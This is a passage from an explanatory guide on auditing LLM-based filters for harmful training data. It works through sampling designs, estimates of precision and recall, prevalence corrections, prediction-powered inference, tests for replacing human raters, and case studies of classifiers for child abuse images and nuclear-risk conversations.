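To estimate precision, the auditor draws a random sample of the flagged documents. Recall also requires a sample of unflagged ones, which several of the audits described earlier lacked. In the invented case, people label both samples:

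| | Documents | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 400 | 16,000 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,960 |

Precision is 400 out of 500, or 80%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Estimated recall is 16,000 / (16,000 + 1,960), or 89%.

The recall estimate is much less certain than it looks because it depends on only four harmful documents found in a sample of 2,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harmful documents is 0.055% to 0.51%. The judge could therefore have missed between 530 and 5,000 harmful documents, which puts recall between 76% and 97%. Uncertainty about precision changes recall by less than a percentage point.

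Human reviewers need a separate sample of the documents that the judge refused to process or gave an unreadable answer for. Counting these documents as unflagged would hide how often they are harmful.

### Using the score to choose what to read

Missed documents often score just below the threshold, so it helps to read more of those. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the auditor divides the unflagged documents at a score of 0.2, then spends the same 2,000 labels like this:

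| Judge's score | Documents | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Estimated misses | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 30,000 | 500 | 30 | 1,800 | 1,200 to 2,500 |
| Below 0.2 | 950,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2,300 |

The recall estimate is now 90%, with a plausible range of about 79% to 93%. The range has narrowed from 21 percentage points to 14 without any extra reading.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring documents. Reviewers found nothing in the 1,500 they read, but the full 950,000 could still contain as many as 2,300 misses. Reading another 2,000 and again finding nothing would raise the lower end of the recall range to 84%. Skipping this group would make the estimate look much more exact, but it would leave out whatever the judge can't recognise at all, possibly including the post about Marta.

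The auditor has to weight each group by its size. Pooling the two samples without weighting them gives 30 harmful documents out of 2,000, or 1.5%. That rate would mean 14,700 misses among the 980,000 unflagged documents and a recall of 52%.

This method works only if scores differ between documents. A judge that reasons before answering may give nearly every answer a probability close to 0 or 1, as gpt-oss-safeguard did in its verdicts on robot instructions. If so, the auditor can instead group documents by how many models in a panel flag them, or by a small classifier's score.

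### Errors by harm, language and source

A good average can hide poor results for one group. Of the 500 sampled flags, 400 might come from ordinary news sites, with 352 correct, and 100 from forums where people write in African American English, with 48 correct. Overall precision is 80%, but it is 88% for the news sites and 48% for the forums. A developer who sees only the average will delete a lot of acceptable writing from the forums.

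The auditor should estimate errors separately for each kind of harm, each language and each main type of source. If precision is around 80%, estimating it to within five points takes about 250 labels per group. A random sample of 500 flags might contain only ten in Ukrainian, so the auditor needs to sample small groups more heavily and then weight the results when calculating the overall figure.

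Testing many groups also turns up differences that are due to chance. If 20 languages all had the same true error rate, about one would still look unusual by the common 5% standard. The auditor can check a surprising result with a fresh sample before changing the filter.

### Correcting an estimate of prevalence

Sometimes the auditor mainly wants to know how much of a corpus is harmful. The share that the judge flags is a biased answer because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

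prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the invented corpus, the judge wrongly flags 4,000 of roughly 982,000 acceptable documents, a false positive rate of 0.41%. The formula gives (2.00 − 0.41) / (89.1 − 0.41), or 1.8%, the same as the 17,960 in a million already estimated from the samples. The correction is more useful for a second corpus that nobody has labelled. If the same judge flags 3% of next month's crawl, the corrected estimate is 2.9%.

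That estimate is right only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new crawl. If the crawl contains many news reports about a war, for example, and the judge's false positive rate on the crawl is 1.5%, the true prevalence would be 1.7%. The correction is very sensitive to this rate when harmful text is rare, because a small error rate on acceptable text can account for a large part of the flags.

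In the Microsoft audit, GPT-4o flagged 2.1% of C4. On the much harder test pages, it had a recall of 79% and a false positive rate of about 6%. Combining these figures gives a prevalence below zero. A negative prevalence is clearly wrong, but a wrong error rate can also produce a believable number. The formula also fails when a judge flags harmful and acceptable documents at nearly the same rate, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

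### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model labels with a few human ones. It starts with the model's answer for the whole corpus and corrects it by the model's average error on a human-labelled sample:

estimate = average model label in the corpus + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

A label is 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable. Suppose people label 2,000 documents drawn at random from the invented corpus. The judge flagged 40 of these, eight wrongly, and missed four harmful ones. The average error, the human label minus the judge's, is (4 − 8) / 2,000, or −0.2 percentage points. The judge flagged 2% of the whole corpus, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share is 1.8%.

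The human labels alone would also give an estimate of 1.8%, since 36 of the 2,000 documents are harmful, but with a margin of error of 0.58 percentage points. The combined method reduces the margin to 0.34 points. People would have to read about 5,900 documents to get that margin from human labels alone. The combined method needs fewer because it uses the sample only to measure the judge's mistakes, which vary less than the labels.

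The method can also correct other results. For example, human labels for a random sample of the comments would have been enough to correct the false rise in toxicity with thread depth that Claude Haiku's labels produced.

Prediction-powered inference, unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, doesn't assume that the judge's error rates carry over from another collection. The human-labelled documents must be drawn from the corpus being studied, either at random or with known probabilities that the auditor corrects for. A poor judge doesn't make the estimate wrong on average, but the margin of error may be no smaller than with human labels alone, or even larger. The method fails if the judge was tuned on the labelled documents, because it will make unusually few errors on them. The method also can't correct human reviewers' errors, including those they make by deferring to the judge. The margin of error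 is also unreliable for very rare harms. If one document in 10,000 contains a leaked medical record, a sample of 2,000 will probably contain none, so the auditor can't learn from it how often the judge misses them.

### Settling disputes, and repeating the check

When the judge and the annotators disagree, either may be wrong. Annotators' mistakes are especially troublesome among unflagged documents. If annotators mislabel one in 500 acceptable documents as harmful, they will report four harmful documents in a sample of 2,000 even if the judge missed nothing. A more experienced reviewer should therefore recheck those four.

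The reviewer should reread both the disagreements and a random sample of the cases on which the judge and the annotators agreed, without seeing who gave which verdict. Rereading only the disagreements would miss cases where both were wrong, repeating the bias in OpenAI's correction of its privacy test. If a dispute comes from an unclear rule, the auditor changes the policy and relabels every affected document.

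A new model, prompt, threshold or crawl can change the error rates. Running a new judge on documents that people have already labelled gives a quick comparison. These labels become less useful if developers keep adjusting the prompt until it does well on them, so people need to label some new documents for each version.

To compare a new judge with an old one, reviewers only need to sample the documents on which the two disagree, because the rest don't affect the comparison. Suppose the new judge keeps 18,000 of the old flags, drops 2,000 and adds 6,000. Reviewers can read 300 of the dropped documents and 300 of the added ones. If 10% of the dropped documents and 20% of the added ones are harmful, the new judge catches a net 1,000 more harmful documents and wrongly flags a net 3,000 more acceptable ones.

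### May a model replace a rater?

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may want to replace one of the annotators with a model. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether this is justified. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 documents. The auditor then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate but doesn't show whether the replacement is justified.

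Suppose reviewers A and B call a page harmful, reviewer C calls it acceptable, and the model calls it harmful. When C is left out, the model and C are each compared with A and B. The model matches both and C matches neither, so the model does better. When A is left out, the model and A each match B but not C, and the tie counts in favor of both.

For each person, the auditor calculates the share of documents on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

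The test can mislead when harm is rare. If two of 100 random documents are harmful and three experts agree on every one, a judge that never flags anything does as well as each expert on 98 documents and worse on two. That gap of two percentage points is well within the allowance of 20, so the judge passes without finding either harmful document. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels. An auditor should also use a test set with many harmful documents and run the test separately for each kind of harm.

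The original test requires the same people to label all the documents. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version without that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per document, replaces one at random with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so alpha may fall to 0.67. A model that never flags anything should fail this version if the sample contains enough harmful documents, because alpha corrects for chance agreement.

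Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On a hate-speech dataset, no model passed with the default prompt. On another dataset, where people rate the safety of conversations with chatbots, human agreement was only 0.20, and ten of the 11 models lowered it. On images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

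Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree. In simulations, a model answering at random could pass when human agreement (alpha) was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model that shares the majority's view can also pass while misjudging jokes that a minority finds hateful. The test can't detect mistakes that people and the model both make. It only checks whether a model can replace one rater in a panel, so a pass doesn't justify removing all the human raters. The judge being audited shouldn't be the replacement, because its own ratings would then help determine its score.

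### Material that few people may read

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most places, so an auditor can't send a sample to ordinary annotators. Software can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints with those of verified cases, but finding new ones requires a classifier. Some developers try to avoid training on illegal images by combining a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age. According to Tech Policy Press, this approach can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

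OpenAI removes such material from its training data and reports confirmed cases to the authorities. In November 2026 it released an image classifier that vetted organisations can use for free. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI was able to train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of abuse.

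*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested the new classifier on user-uploaded images and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be right (1 / 0.52 = 1.9). That doesn't establish how often the flags are right, since precision could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. At one partner company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images. Lower-confidence flags are probably right less often, and none of these figures counts the abusive images that the classifier missed in real use.

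The test on past cases does measure misses, and it shows a serious racial disparity. The classifier detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, so its miss rate was two and a half to four times as high for the first group. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the figures, since other developers of such classifiers don't. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and that its precision can differ greatly between real traffic and the test set. The test also covers only abuse that somebody found, so recall may be lower on kinds that usually escape notice.

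Some of the criteria for recognising dangerous text about nuclear weapons are secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could legally share, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations with its Claude models. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic then generated more than 300 test prompts, and the agency checked whether the classifier's verdicts were right. This protected the agency's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users.

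The classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which means about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and even with no mistakes among those 80, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 4%. In real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless, a rate like that would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Once Anthropic put the classifier into use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic caught those mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it reviews several flagged conversations together.

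Both classifiers examine what people send to online services, but an auditor of training data could use similar arrangements. An organisation with legal access could keep the labelled test set, run the developer's filter on it and return only the number of errors for each group. ROOST reports that OpenAI has called for shared, independent testing of abuse classifiers. Such a test can't measure how often a filter is wrong on a particular developer's corpus. To measure that, authorised reviewers have to read a sample of the flagged and unflagged text in a secure setting, with limits on how much disturbing material each person sees.

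### What software can decide, and what needs a person

People can't review every flag in a large corpus. If a judge flags 2% of 400 million documents and each flag takes a minute to read, reading them all would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work. Software has to make most of the individual decisions, and it can do so safely when each mistake does little harm and people have measured the error rate. It can mask ordinary email addresses, remove copies of verified abuse images and delete pages that score far above the threshold.

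A person should review a decision when a mistake could affect many documents or somebody's life. Deleting every page on Firebase from the Slovak corpus would remove 1.4 million pages, so somebody should first check a sample for ordinary websites. Someone who knows the period should check samples of rewritten historical newspapers. Trained reviewers should confirm a suspected abuse image before anyone reports a person to the authorities. ROOST notes that organisations can get OpenAI's classifier only if they have a way to review what it flags.

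People also have to write the policy and choose the threshold, because error rates don't show how much acceptable text is worth losing to remove harmful text. In the invented case, the new judge caught 1,000 more harmful documents but wrongly flagged 3,000 more acceptable ones. A developer should accept that result if the harmful documents explain how to make a nerve agent, but not if they only contain swearing.
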